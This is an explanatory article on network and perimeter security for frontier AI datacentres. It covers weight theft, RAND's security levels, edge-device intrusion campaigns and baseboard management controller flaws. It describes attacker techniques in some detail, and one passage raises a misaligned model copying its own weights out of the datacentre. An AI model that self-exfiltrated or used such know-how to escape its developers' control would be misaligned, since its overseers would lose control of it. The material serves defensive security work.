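# Perimeter and network-access security for frontier AI datacentres

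## Model weights, their attackers and the networks of an AI datacentre

Network security for an AI datacentre controls who and what may connect to its machines, and what data may leave them. At companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time), the most valuable thing it protects is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. The possible thieves range from amateurs to the intelligence services of large states, and the defences range from promptly fixing faulty firewalls to having no outside connection at all. Most of these defences are older than modern AI, but weights are unusual to defend because the file is enormous and the company has to use it constantly to answer requests from strangers on the internet.

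### What a thief would be taking

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large grids of weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Everything the model has learned is then stored in the weights, and the program that does the multiplying is short by comparison.

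Producing model weights is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies much of this field's vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model would take money, chips, training data and the engineers' accumulated know-how. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief may be able to infer the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the layers, from the structure of the weights.

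A developer whose weights are stolen also loses control over how the model is used. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, close accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that whoever steals the weights can remove that safety training.

Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief all of the model's value. The stolen copy gets no updates, and a better model may overtake it within months. The thief also does not get the methods for building the successor. Thiergart thinks those methods are even harder to protect than weights, since a secret may be a couple of lines of code, which no defence that relies on the large size of the stolen data will catch. The claim that weights carry most of a model's value therefore holds on the day of the theft but weakens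 afterwards.

The size of the file follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 1 terabyte (TB, or 10¹² bytes) at one byte per weight, 2 TB at two bytes and 0.5 TB at half a byte. Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, but in 2024 RAND assumed that frontier models needed terabytes of storage and expected them to grow. Storing each weight in fewer bytes reduces the model's quality somewhat, but often not by much, so a defender should plan for the theft of the smallest version still worth stealing, which may be half the size of the file on disk. The files that engineers save during training can be several times larger than the weights because they include data needed to resume training. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need that data.

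*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls model weights uniquely defensible because of their size. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or read it out over the telephone, and it is hard to move that much unnoticed.

Encryption can protect model weights while they sit on a disk or cross a cable, because a thief who copies the encrypted file without the key cannot use it. To answer a question, however, the chips have to multiply the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for frontier models. The system therefore has to decrypt the weights at the chips that use them, and the decrypted weights have to be available there for as long as the model is in service.

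Confidential computing narrows the gap by setting up a protected zone in the hardware that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. A separate server releases the decryption key only after the hardware has proved which software it is running. The weights are still unencrypted inside the zone. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for weight security, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

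The company also has to protect more than one copy of the weights. A 1 TB model does not fit on a single accelerator, the specialised chip that does the model's calculations. With 192 GB of memory per chip, at least six chips have to share the model. The company runs many such groups in parallel to meet customer demand, and each group needs a complete set of usable weights.

### The networks inside

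Companies publish little about the layout of their datacentres, and the details differ. The usual pattern has six parts.

Staff work on the office network, which may be in another city. It connects their laptops and carries their mail, chat and source code. Ideally it holds no weights, although Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers' machines sometimes still did. It matters to attackers mainly because the people with access to everything else use it. thezvi reported in the AI newsletter *AI #192* that red teamers (hackers who test defences without malicious intent) had got into Anthropic's Slack chat system through flaws in third-party products.

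The public-facing serving network receives customers' requests. Its outermost machines are part of the network edge, the devices where a private network meets the internet or another organisation's network. Edge devices include firewalls, routers, load balancers (which spread incoming traffic over many servers) and VPN gateways (which let staff connect from outside over an encrypted connection). Many of these devices are designed to accept traffic from strangers.

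A storage system holds the weights when no chip is using them. Each group of accelerators must load the full model from storage quickly when it starts up, so the connection between them needs high bandwidth. An intruder who controls an accelerator server may already have access to the stored weights over that connection.

The accelerators exchange partial results many times for every token over a very fast network called a fabric. Engineers build it for speed and leave out most of the checks that an ordinary network performs. Machines on the fabric tend to accept traffic from one another without verifying it.

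A separate management network connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on most servers' motherboards that can control the server remotely even when it is switched off. Technicians use it to restart a frozen machine or reinstall its software without walking to the rack. IAPS calls this network "out-of-band" and the main networks "in-band", and lists both, along with covert channels, as ways for stolen weights to leave.

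Finally, developers that rent their machines use the cloud provider's control software, which creates servers, attaches disks to them, sets firewall rules and grants permissions. This software and the management network together form the management plane, the interfaces and networks that people use to configure, update and restart machines, as opposed to those that carry the machines' ordinary work. Two networks often share the same switches and cables and are separated only by a setting in this software, so an account with enough permissions can connect networks that look separate on the diagram.

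### One request and one login

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax form. The browser encrypts the question and sends it to a load balancer, which passes it to a gateway program. The gateway checks that the account is genuine and within its quota, and usually runs the text through a filter for forbidden uses. A scheduler then picks a group of accelerators that already has the model in memory. These chips process the question through every layer of weights, exchanging partial results over the fabric, and produce one token of the answer. They repeat this for each further token until the answer is complete. The answer then passes through another filter and returns to the browser by the same route.

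The weights stay inside the datacentre when the model answers users. An answer of a thousand tokens is about 750 words, or roughly 5 kilobytes, so a 1 TB file of weights is as large as 200 million such answers. A very popular service may send that many in a day, so the total traffic leaving the building may not reveal a theft. A terabyte sent from one machine, or to one unfamiliar address, is much harder to explain as normal traffic.

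An administrator repairing one of those servers connects by a different route. She signs in to the company's identity service with a password and a small hardware key. A VPN gateway checks the login, and perhaps the condition of her laptop, then lets her through to a jump host, a locked-down machine that gives access to the inner networks and records what she does. From there she logs in to the server's operating system. If the server has frozen, she uses its BMC instead, over the management network. With rented machines, she may do the whole job from the cloud provider's web console.

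The chatbot user can only send text to a model, whereas the administrator can install software, copy files and change the rules about who else may connect. Someone who takes over the administrator's laptop after she has signed in may gain all those powers, even if she signed in with a hardware key. Administrator access therefore deserves more suspicion than chatbot access, although far fewer people use it.

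### Terms for an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or settings that lets someone do what the owner never intended. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it. Known vulnerabilities far outnumber those that attackers are known to have exploited. RAND counted almost 30,000 vulnerabilities of the highest severity over a decade, or about 3,000 a year. A crowdsourced register listed at least 186 vulnerabilities of any severity that were discovered in 2022 and that attackers had exploited, though it can only include attacks that somebody noticed.

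A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with it. Updating promptly doesn't protect against a zero-day, since there is no update to install.

Lateral movement means going from the first machine an intruder controls to others on the same or connected networks. This happened in October 2026 to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described how criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines on a network Fireworks did not run. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, ran an unauthorised program there and accessed customers' data.

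Exfiltration is carrying data out of a network without permission. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional committee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents for several stages of an attack, including exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much defence a datacentre needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind each operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Each also has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, with a benchmark that lists the measures RAND estimated to be the minimum for stopping that class.

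| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Some measures in its benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, guarded datacentres |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A software interface that makes copying weights difficult; two independent security layers |
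| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

By definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker. The definition of SL5 is more cautious, requiring only a plausible claim that the system stops most operations by its class of attacker. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

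The two highest classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5, may involve the same people. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run standard operations more than a hundred times a year, but top-priority ones only a handful of times. Whether an agency operates at OC4 or OC5 depends on how badly its government wants the target. A developer therefore cannot settle on SL4 permanently, because it becomes more likely to face an OC5 attacker as its model becomes more capable.

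RAND based these levels on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 routes by which someone might steal weights. Attackers have already used most of these routes in the real world. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant route, and adjusted the assignments after further rounds of comment. The levels therefore rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement is enough reason to place less confidence in an SL4 rating than in an SL2 rating.

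Many of the 38 routes on RAND's list lie outside the network, including bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Thiergart would also count the AI systems themselves as insiders, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the datacentre.

### Three steps of a theft

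RAND describes its attack routes as ways to "reach, gain access to, and exfiltrate" weights. It helps to divide a theft through the network into getting in, reaching the weights and carrying them out, because different defences act at each stage.

Getting in means gaining control of a machine or account on the private side of the edge. Patching (installing vendors' fixes), strong logins and keeping management interfaces off the internet all work mainly at this step. An insider doesn't need this step, and a supplier with a standing connection may not either.

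From that first foothold, the intruder must move to a place where the weights are readable. Access controls limit what each account can open. An allowlist, a rule that permits only listed programs, users or network destinations, can stop an intruder's tools from running. If the weights are encrypted in storage, the intruder must find the key as well as the file. The company can also put the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds only the weights and the systems that must read them. Patching matters again at this stage because intruders use flaws in internal machines to move from one to another.

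To carry the weights out, a thief must move roughly a terabyte to a machine they control. An egress cap, which sets a fixed limit on how much data may leave in a given time, and an allowlist of destinations act only on this last step. A data diode, whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, can block the way out if it points inward. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, acts on both the first step and the last. It also rules out serving customers over the internet, which is why RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception for weights in production use.

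A hypothetical example shows how the division reduces risk. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting in, then a 40 per cent chance of reaching the weights, then a 10 per cent chance of carrying them out. The chance of a complete theft is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, even though no single defence is especially strong. But if the attacker gets in with a stolen administrator account that can also open the storage and raise the egress cap, the second and third defences no longer help, and the chance of theft rises to 50 per cent. Three products controlled by the same account are therefore closer to one layer than three, which is why RAND counts *independent* layers in its higher levels.

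### The public record

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier developer's weights through a network intrusion. However, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. By most accounts, those files came from people with legitimate access to them.

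The nearest confirmed case is again Fireworks. In early October 2026 the company found that someone had misused its internal credentials, and at first it reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it revised this, saying the intruder had reached "incomplete model weights" in a limited set of accounts, according to David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*, a security engineer's summary of the company's bulletins. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) gives a matching account. These were models in customers' accounts at a hosting company, and part of a model may be of little use, since each layer depends on the ones before it.

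In OpenAI's known breach of early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where staff discussed their technology, but ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reported no sign that training data or algorithms were exposed.

Distillation, which the press often also calls theft, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the first gains abilities without anyone copying the second's weights. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* covers a campaign in which, according to OpenAI, operators extracted its models' hidden reasoning without breaking into any database. OpenAI linked a core group of them to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The operators' requests came in through the serving network like any customer's, so a firewall or an air-gapped store of weights would not have stopped them.

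The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach but not the public, and IAPS notes that most AI companies have had no duty to report such incidents. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. The defences are also not strong enough to rule out a theft. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were rated at or slightly below SL3.

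## The network edge: firewalls, VPN gateways and routers

Someone who attacks an AI company over the internet usually reaches its edge devices first. The perimeter is the owner's policy on which people, machines and data belong inside and what may cross, though people often use the word for the edge devices too. A company may count its chat messages as inside the perimeter even when they are stored on a supplier's servers, which its own firewalls don't protect.

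Internal segmentation divides the private network into zones and sets rules for the traffic between them, so that a laptop on the office network cannot connect directly to the weight storage. The same model of firewall can protect the edge or separate internal zones, but at the edge it has to handle traffic from anyone in the world, rather than only from machines already inside. In a theft of weights, the edge mainly affects whether an intruder gets in, and segmentation mainly affects what they can reach afterwards.

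### Why edge devices attract attackers

A VPN gateway has to accept connections from anyone who finds its address and show them a login page, and it must read what they send before it can refuse them. This requires a lot of code to interpret web requests, certificates and encryption settings. A mistake in that code may let an attacker take control of the device without logging in. Strong staff passwords and hardware keys don't prevent this, because the attack happens before the gateway checks them.

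An intruder who controls the device can also use it to reach other systems. It passes staff logins to the company's identity service, often stores passwords or keys of its own, and has routes to many internal machines. In a passage quoted by the training organisation SANS, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributed the appeal of edge devices to their "extensive reach into an organization's network and integrations with identity management systems".

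Defenders can see very little of what happens on edge devices. Companies put monitoring software on laptops and servers to report suspicious programs, but many edge devices cannot run it. *M-Trends 2026*, a yearly report by Google's security firm Mandiant on the break-ins it investigates, explains that makers keep the operating systems minimal to save computing power, and that the built-in storage usually holds little beyond settings and program files. Investigators therefore find few traces. The devices' software is normally closed, so owners can't inspect it either. Owners also put off updates because a restart may disconnect everybody, and some leave these devices out of their repair programmes.

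In cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, a Chinese-linked espionage group, UNC5221, used two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months. The group took credentials from the gateway's configuration files, used them to log in to the VPN, and moved on to the backup and virtualisation systems. In one case it copied a backup of the system that managed privileged logins and extracted the credentials outside the victim's network. At an AI company, such credentials could include those for accounts with access to the stored model weights.

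Another Chinese-linked group, UNC5807, spied on telecommunications companies. Mandiant considers its activity generally consistent with what public reports call Salt Typhoon. The group used the devices' built-in diagnostic functions to copy passing traffic, and found passwords in it that other systems had sent unencrypted. It later gathered the stolen data on edge devices, which were less closely monitored, and uploaded it from there. An intruder can therefore use the edge to take data out as well as to get in. A firewall typically has far too little storage to hold a terabyte of model weights, so the thief would have to stream the file through it from somewhere inside the network.

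### The Cisco ASA campaign

Cisco's long-established Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) combines a firewall with a VPN gateway. On 25 September 2025, CISA announced that an advanced attacker was exploiting zero-days in ASA devices in a widespread campaign. CISA's emergency directive that day, *ED 25-03*, required US civilian agencies to look for intruders as well as install the fixes.

The attackers had two flaws to work with. One, CVE-2025-20362, was a missing authorisation check: the device granted a request without first establishing that the sender had permission. The other, CVE-2025-20333, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold, so that part of the input spills over and may end up running as instructions. According to CISA, attackers could use the zero-days to run their own code on an ASA from the internet without logging in.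 The remedy for both was an update from Cisco. (CISA (2026) attached the two descriptions to the opposite numbers in a later bulletin, apparently by mistake, since Hackread's *Cisco Firewalls Hit by Stealthy FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026) also gives CVE-2025-20362 as the missing check.)

The intruders altered the boot loader, the small program that starts everything else, to keep their access through restarts, which normally clear a computer's memory, and upgrades, which replace its main software. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), analyses their tools. RayInitiator, the altered boot code, let the intruders load a second program, LINE VIPER, into memory. It worked on ASA models from 2012 that lack secure boot, a check that start-up software carries a valid cryptographic signature.

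With LINE VIPER the intruders could run administrator commands, record what administrators typed, and let their own computers skip the VPN's login checks. They could also capture login traffic without the capture appearing in the list an administrator would check. LINE VIPER suppressed only selected log messages, which is harder to notice than switching logging off entirely, as the same kind of tool had done in 2024. Each victim's copy was different, so NCSC could not publish a fingerprint for others to search for. The versions NCSC analysed targeted firmware that was up to date at the time of the investigation, so prompt updating would not have kept the intruders out.

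CISA gave agencies until the end of the next day to copy the memory of every public-facing ASA hardware appliance and submit it for analysis. If the analysis found an intruder, the agency had to disconnect the device but leave it switched on, presumably because cutting the power would erase the evidence. Agencies had until 30 September to permanently disconnect any model whose support ended on or before that date, unless they reported a critical need. By 26 September, they had to update the devices they were keeping, and they had to install every later update within 48 hours of its release. The directive did not bind the military, the intelligence agencies or private companies, though CISA let outsiders submit memory copies too.

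CISA also wrote that secure boot on Cisco's newer Firepower devices would detect this tampering. That was a reason to prefer newer hardware, but in April 2026 CISA and NCSC disclosed FIRESTARTER, malware for Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. According to Cisco (2026), the attackers' new foothold was in the base operating system beneath the firewall software and remained after the owner upgraded to the fixed releases of September 2025.

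The Record reported that hackers returned to at least one federal agency's device in March 2026 without exploiting the original flaws again. CISA found the malware there after continuous network monitoring turned up suspicious connections, according to CyberScoop, which also reported that Cisco's researchers attributed it to the group behind a 2024 espionage campaign called ArcaneDoor. A copy of CISA's analysis at Fixed Intel (2026) indicates that cutting the power removes the malware but an ordinary restart does not. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that CISA's new orders required device memory checks by 24 April and hard resets by 30 April.

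Updating an exposed gateway fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. The company that runs the gateway also has to examine the device and replace every password and key that passed through it. In this case, monitoring the network around the firewall revealed the intrusion, because an intruder on the firewall could not falsify that traffic as easily as the firewall's own records.

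### The SD-WAN campaign of 2026

A software-defined wide area network (SD-WAN) connects a company's sites and uses a central controller to route traffic between them. In February 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of attacks on Cisco's SD-WAN. The Record's *Five Eyes allies warn hackers are actively exploiting Cisco SD-WAN flaws* reported that the agencies blamed "an advanced threat actor". Some of the exploitation dated back to 2023.

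The main flaw, CVE-2026-20127, was an authentication bypass that let an attacker gain administrative access without valid credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* gives it a severity score of 10, the maximum. The attackers used it to add what the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security called a "malicious rogue peer", a device that the rest of the network accepted as legitimate. Encrypting the links between sites does not protect against such a device, because the network treats it as a valid endpoint of those links.

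They then seem to have used an older flaw to take full control. Infosecurity Magazine reported the agencies' view that the attackers probably downgraded the controller to a version with a known 2022 flaw, exploited the flaw, and restored the original version. An administrator who checked the version number afterwards would have found nothing wrong. A device that refuses to install older, vulnerable software would have blocked the downgrade.

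CISA responded with a second emergency directive, ED 26-03. According to MeriTalk (2026), agencies had a first deadline on 26 February, then until 5 p.m. on 27 February to install the updates. Canada's *Critical vulnerability affecting Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN* (2026) advised collecting logs and snapshots, patching, hunting for signs of an intruder, and tightening the settings. Collecting the evidence first makes sense because an update can overwrite it.

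For a developer that trains and serves models in several cities, a compromised SD-WAN controller would be worse than a compromised ASA, because the controller directs traffic for every connected site and the ASA gives an intruder only one gateway. Neither campaign has a publicly known victim among frontier AI developers.

### How many breaches involve the edge

In the two best-known annual surveys, attackers now get in through software flaws more often than by any other route. The figure is 31 per cent in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, against 13 per cent for stolen or guessed credentials. Mandiant puts it at 32 per cent, ahead of voice phishing (deceiving staff by telephone) at 11 per cent. These figures cover flaws in all kinds of software, and the three that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were in business applications from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, not edge devices.

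Verizon's figure for network equipment is much lower. Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for such devices, reports from the 2026 edition that VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches featured in 5 per cent of breaches, up from 1.5 per cent a year earlier. With more than 22,000 breaches in total, that would be around 1,100. Part of the rise is due to Verizon classifying some remote-access cases under network equipment instead of servers. The 5 per cent also includes breaches that affected a network device at any stage, not only those that began there. A single breach can affect several kinds of asset, so the shares in Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) add up to more than 100 per cent, with servers at 84 per cent, people at 23 per cent and network devices at the same 5 per cent.

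Another figure, 22 per cent, is still cited, sometimes as a 2026 result, but it comes from Verizon's 2025 edition. It is the share of edge devices and VPNs among breaches that involved an exploited flaw, not of all breaches. SecurityWeek reported that exploited flaws accounted for 20 per cent of initial access that year, which puts the share of all breaches at about 4 per cent (0.22 × 0.20), close to the newer figure.

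The way each organisation gathered its cases limits what an AI developer can learn from the figures. Verizon pools anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. Its 2026 edition covers the year to the end of October 2025, and the 31 per cent figure is based on 19,905 breaches, excluding those caused by error or by insiders misusing their access. Mandiant counts only targeted attacks that it investigated itself during 2025, and its percentages cover only cases in which it could identify how the attackers got in. Neither dataset is a random sample of companies, and both omit intrusions that nobody noticed.

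There are two reasons to think the 5 per cent figure understates the danger to model weights. First, an intruder on a device with poor logs is less likely to be caught or traced, so breaches through edge devices are probably missing from the counts more often than others. Second, most of Verizon's cases are financially motivated, whereas the thieves who most worry AI developers work for states. Espionage was a motive in 3 per cent of breaches at financial firms and 15 per cent at manufacturers. The ASA and SD-WAN campaigns show that advanced attackers put serious effort into edge devices. Espionage also goes undetected for longer, with a median of 122 days before discovery against 14 days for all cases, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). These data don't show how far the true share for state attackers exceeds 5 per cent.

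### Devices that no longer receive updates

Manufacturers eventually stop issuing fixes for old devices, so any flaw found later stays open for as long as the device is in use. In a joint fact sheet, CISA and NCSC warned that state-backed attackers exploit unsupported load balancers, firewalls, routers and VPN gateways to get into networks and stay there.

CISA turned the warning into an order for civilian agencies in February 2026, with Binding Operational Directive 26-02. Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* sets out the timetable:

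| Time from the directive | What agencies must have done |
|---|---|
| At once | Updated supported devices that still run unsupported software, where a supported version exists |
| 3 months | Listed their unsupported edge devices |
| 12 months | Removed devices whose support had already ended |
| 18 months | Replaced all the unsupported devices they had identified |
| 24 months | Set up a continuous process for discovering such devices |

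A year is a long time to leave a known weakness exposed to the internet, and in the ASA emergency CISA allowed only five days for the oldest models. The longer deadline probably reflects how hard it is to replace equipment that a whole office depends on. An AI company doesn't have to follow this timetable, and one that built its datacentres recently should have few devices old enough to be covered by it. Its offices, or the older companies it works with, may have more.

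The directive would have removed the ASA models on which NCSC found RayInitiator, since all of them had reached or were about to reach the end of support, but not the newer Firepower devices that FIRESTARTER infected. Replacing old equipment is worthwhile because it eliminates flaws, but a current support contract is poor evidence that a gateway has not been compromised.

### Do the largest AI operators have this problem?

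One could object that all this concerns ordinary offices with equipment bought from Cisco, while the companies that hold frontier weights have some of the world's most capable network engineers. The usual example is Google, which began to rebuild how its staff reach internal systems after a state-linked intrusion that it disclosed in 2010. It has publicly described the result, BeyondCorp, since 2014.

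In a traditional network, staff who connect through the VPN get more access because they are inside the network. Google's BeyondCorp instead sends each request for an internal application through an internet-facing access proxy. The proxy checks who the user is and whether the laptop is company-managed and in a secure state, then decides whether to let that user open that application on that laptop. Being in a Google office gives the user no extra access. BeyondCorp is an example of zero trust, the principle that a position on the network is never sufficient reason to grant access.

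BeyondCorp greatly limits what an intruder can do with a stolen login. On a traditional VPN, an intruder with one employee's password may be able to probe thousands of internal machines. Under BeyondCorp, the password alone should fail because the intruder lacks a recognised laptop, and even a hijacked laptop gives access only to the applications its owner uses. If the owner administers the weight storage, that access may still be enough to steal the weights.

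An access proxy is still part of the network edge. It faces the internet and has to read input before it knows who sent it, so it can have the same kinds of flaw as a VPN gateway. However, a company that writes its own proxy can inspect the code, monitor the servers it runs on and fix flaws without waiting for a supplier. An attacker who took control of the proxy could also tamper with the access decisions that every application behind it relies on.

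The other answer to the objection is that a frontier developer depends on networks it did not build. The quality of the evidence varies widely between these networks.

AI developers' use of rented capacity is well documented. Anthropic has announced large computing agreements with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. The intrusion at Fireworks, which began at a provider hosting some of its research machines, shows that an attacker can get from a provider's network into a customer's, but not that a faulty firewall was involved. Renting from Google or Amazon may also mean relying on gateways that those companies designed themselves, which supports the objection more than the reply.

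**Newer cloud firms.** Younger companies, which are building very fast, probably buy more of their edge equipment ready-made, but this is an inference because they publish almost nothing about it. When CISA updated its ASA directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, required providers to carry out the directive's actions and report back by 29 April. Officials evidently thought cloud companies might have affected devices, but their notice does not mention AI or identify any provider that had them.

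**Contractors.** Verizon found third-party involvement in 48 per cent of breaches, while Mandiant found that attackers got in by compromising a third party in only 5 per cent of the cases it could trace. Verizon's measure is broader, which probably explains much of the difference. Both figures cover all industries, and neither measures how often the contractor's edge device was at fault. There is no public count of breaches involving AI developers' contractors.

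**Office networks.** A hacker entered OpenAI's internal forum in 2023, and outside testers got into Anthropic's Slack. These cases support the claim that an office network can be easier to enter than a datacentre's. Public accounts do not attribute either breach to a firewall or VPN gateway.

Even wealthy, skilled companies can depend on commercial edge devices. JPMorganChase has one of the largest technology budgets of any company. According to Eclypsium, its head of security, Pat Opet, told a conference in 2026 that half of the critical vulnerabilities the bank had dealt with in the past year were on perimeter devices. The proportion may differ at AI companies, which are newer and have less inherited equipment.

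The objection is therefore strongest for Google's own staff access, where detailed public descriptions support it. Outsiders know that the other frontier developers rent machines and that intruders have reached their office systems, but not which gateways protect those machines or systems. IAPS gives a reason not to assume that these gateways are secure, which is that a private company does not bear all the harm a breach does to society and so will tend to spend too little on preventing one. A developer that cannot be sure of every gateway, whether its own or its provider's, should arrange its network so that an intruder who controls any one of them gains neither an administrator's login nor a route to the weights.

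## Management interfaces: the controls beneath the operating system

An intruder who gets past the edge will probably look next for the management plane, through which staff configure, update and restart machines. Management traffic is tiny compared with an AI datacentre's ordinary traffic, and consists mostly of temperature readings, restart commands and the occasional update to firmware, the software built into a device that runs before anything else. But a single management command can replace all the software on a machine.

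Engineers call management "out-of-band" when it has its own connection, which keeps working after the main network or the server's operating system has failed. On most servers, that connection leads to the baseboard management controller (BMC).

### What a BMC can do

A BMC is a complete computer with its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, and it often runs its own copy of Linux. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk by the founder of the network security company runZero, a BMC starts before the server does, and only cutting the mains power stops it.

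With one login to the BMC, a technician can turn the server on or off, use its screen, keyboard and text console, and update its firmware. She can also connect a file on her laptop to a server in another city as a virtual disk, which the server treats like a plugged-in USB stick, and start the server from it. Operators install software on thousands of machines this way, but anyone else with the login can use the same method to start those machines with their own software.

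Security programs run on the host, meaning the server's main computer and its operating system. They can inspect the host's files and memory but not the BMC's, which are elsewhere on the motherboard. In joint guidance published in June 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA considered antivirus programs, endpoint monitoring and intrusion detection ineffective against a compromised BMC. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes the guidance at length. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) also warns that sometimes neither the infrastructure team nor the security team takes responsibility for BMCs.

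In 2021, researchers found malware called iLOBleed on the BMCs of HPE servers. By Moore's account, it had been there since about 2020. It could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed simulated the update and remained in place. Reinstalling the operating system would not have removed it either, because that rewrites only the host's disk.

### Other devices with similar powers

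Serial console servers connect to the maintenance ports of many switches and routers at once. Networked KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) devices give remote control of machines that have no BMC. runZero's *Out-of-Band, Part 1* warns that such devices often have weaker security than the systems they control, and mentions that North Korean operatives have used networked KVMs to appear to be working from another country.

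Some management tools are only software. A virtualisation manager creates and moves virtual machines, and its administrator can usually copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to the machine. That makes the manager an obvious next target for an attacker who has compromised a gateway, and the espionage group UNC5221 took this route in 2025. AI clusters also have schedulers that decide which program runs on which accelerator, and managers that configure the fabric. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing standards, groups these with BMCs and calls them all a "blast radius multiplier", because one compromise can spread across a cluster.

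An intruder could use the controllers for power and cooling to shut down a hall. The controllers cannot read weights, but they could give an intruder a first foothold if they share a network with more valuable machines. *Securing data centers in the agentic AI era*, by the security software vendor Tenable, therefore recommends strictly separating older building systems from the rest of the datacentre.

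### NVIDIA's study of BMC firmware

The best public examination of a BMC used in AI servers comes from NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws. While analysing NVIDIA hardware, the team found bugs in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) makes and many server makers use. The team presented the work at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023 (DEF CON, *Breaking BMC*, 2023).

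NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware. Some flaws exposed passwords, because the firmware encrypted them but stored the keys beside them. Others gave logged-in users far more control over the baseboard management controller (BMC) than any account should have.

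Attackers could exploit one of the most serious flaws without logging in. It was a buffer overflow, the same type of flaw as in the Cisco ASA campaign, in code that ran during login attempts. The firmware also lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years, such as placing programs at unpredictable positions in memory and blocking data from running as instructions. The team wrote that this made the flaw easy to exploit.

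The team then used the BMC's remote console to change the server's start-up settings and open a command line on the host without a host password. Secure boot was off on the test machine, but the team also showed that the BMC could switch it off by writing to the chip that stores the host's start-up settings. The host's disk was unencrypted, so the team could read its files. Strong passwords and hardware keys on an accelerator server therefore give little protection from somebody who controls its BMC.

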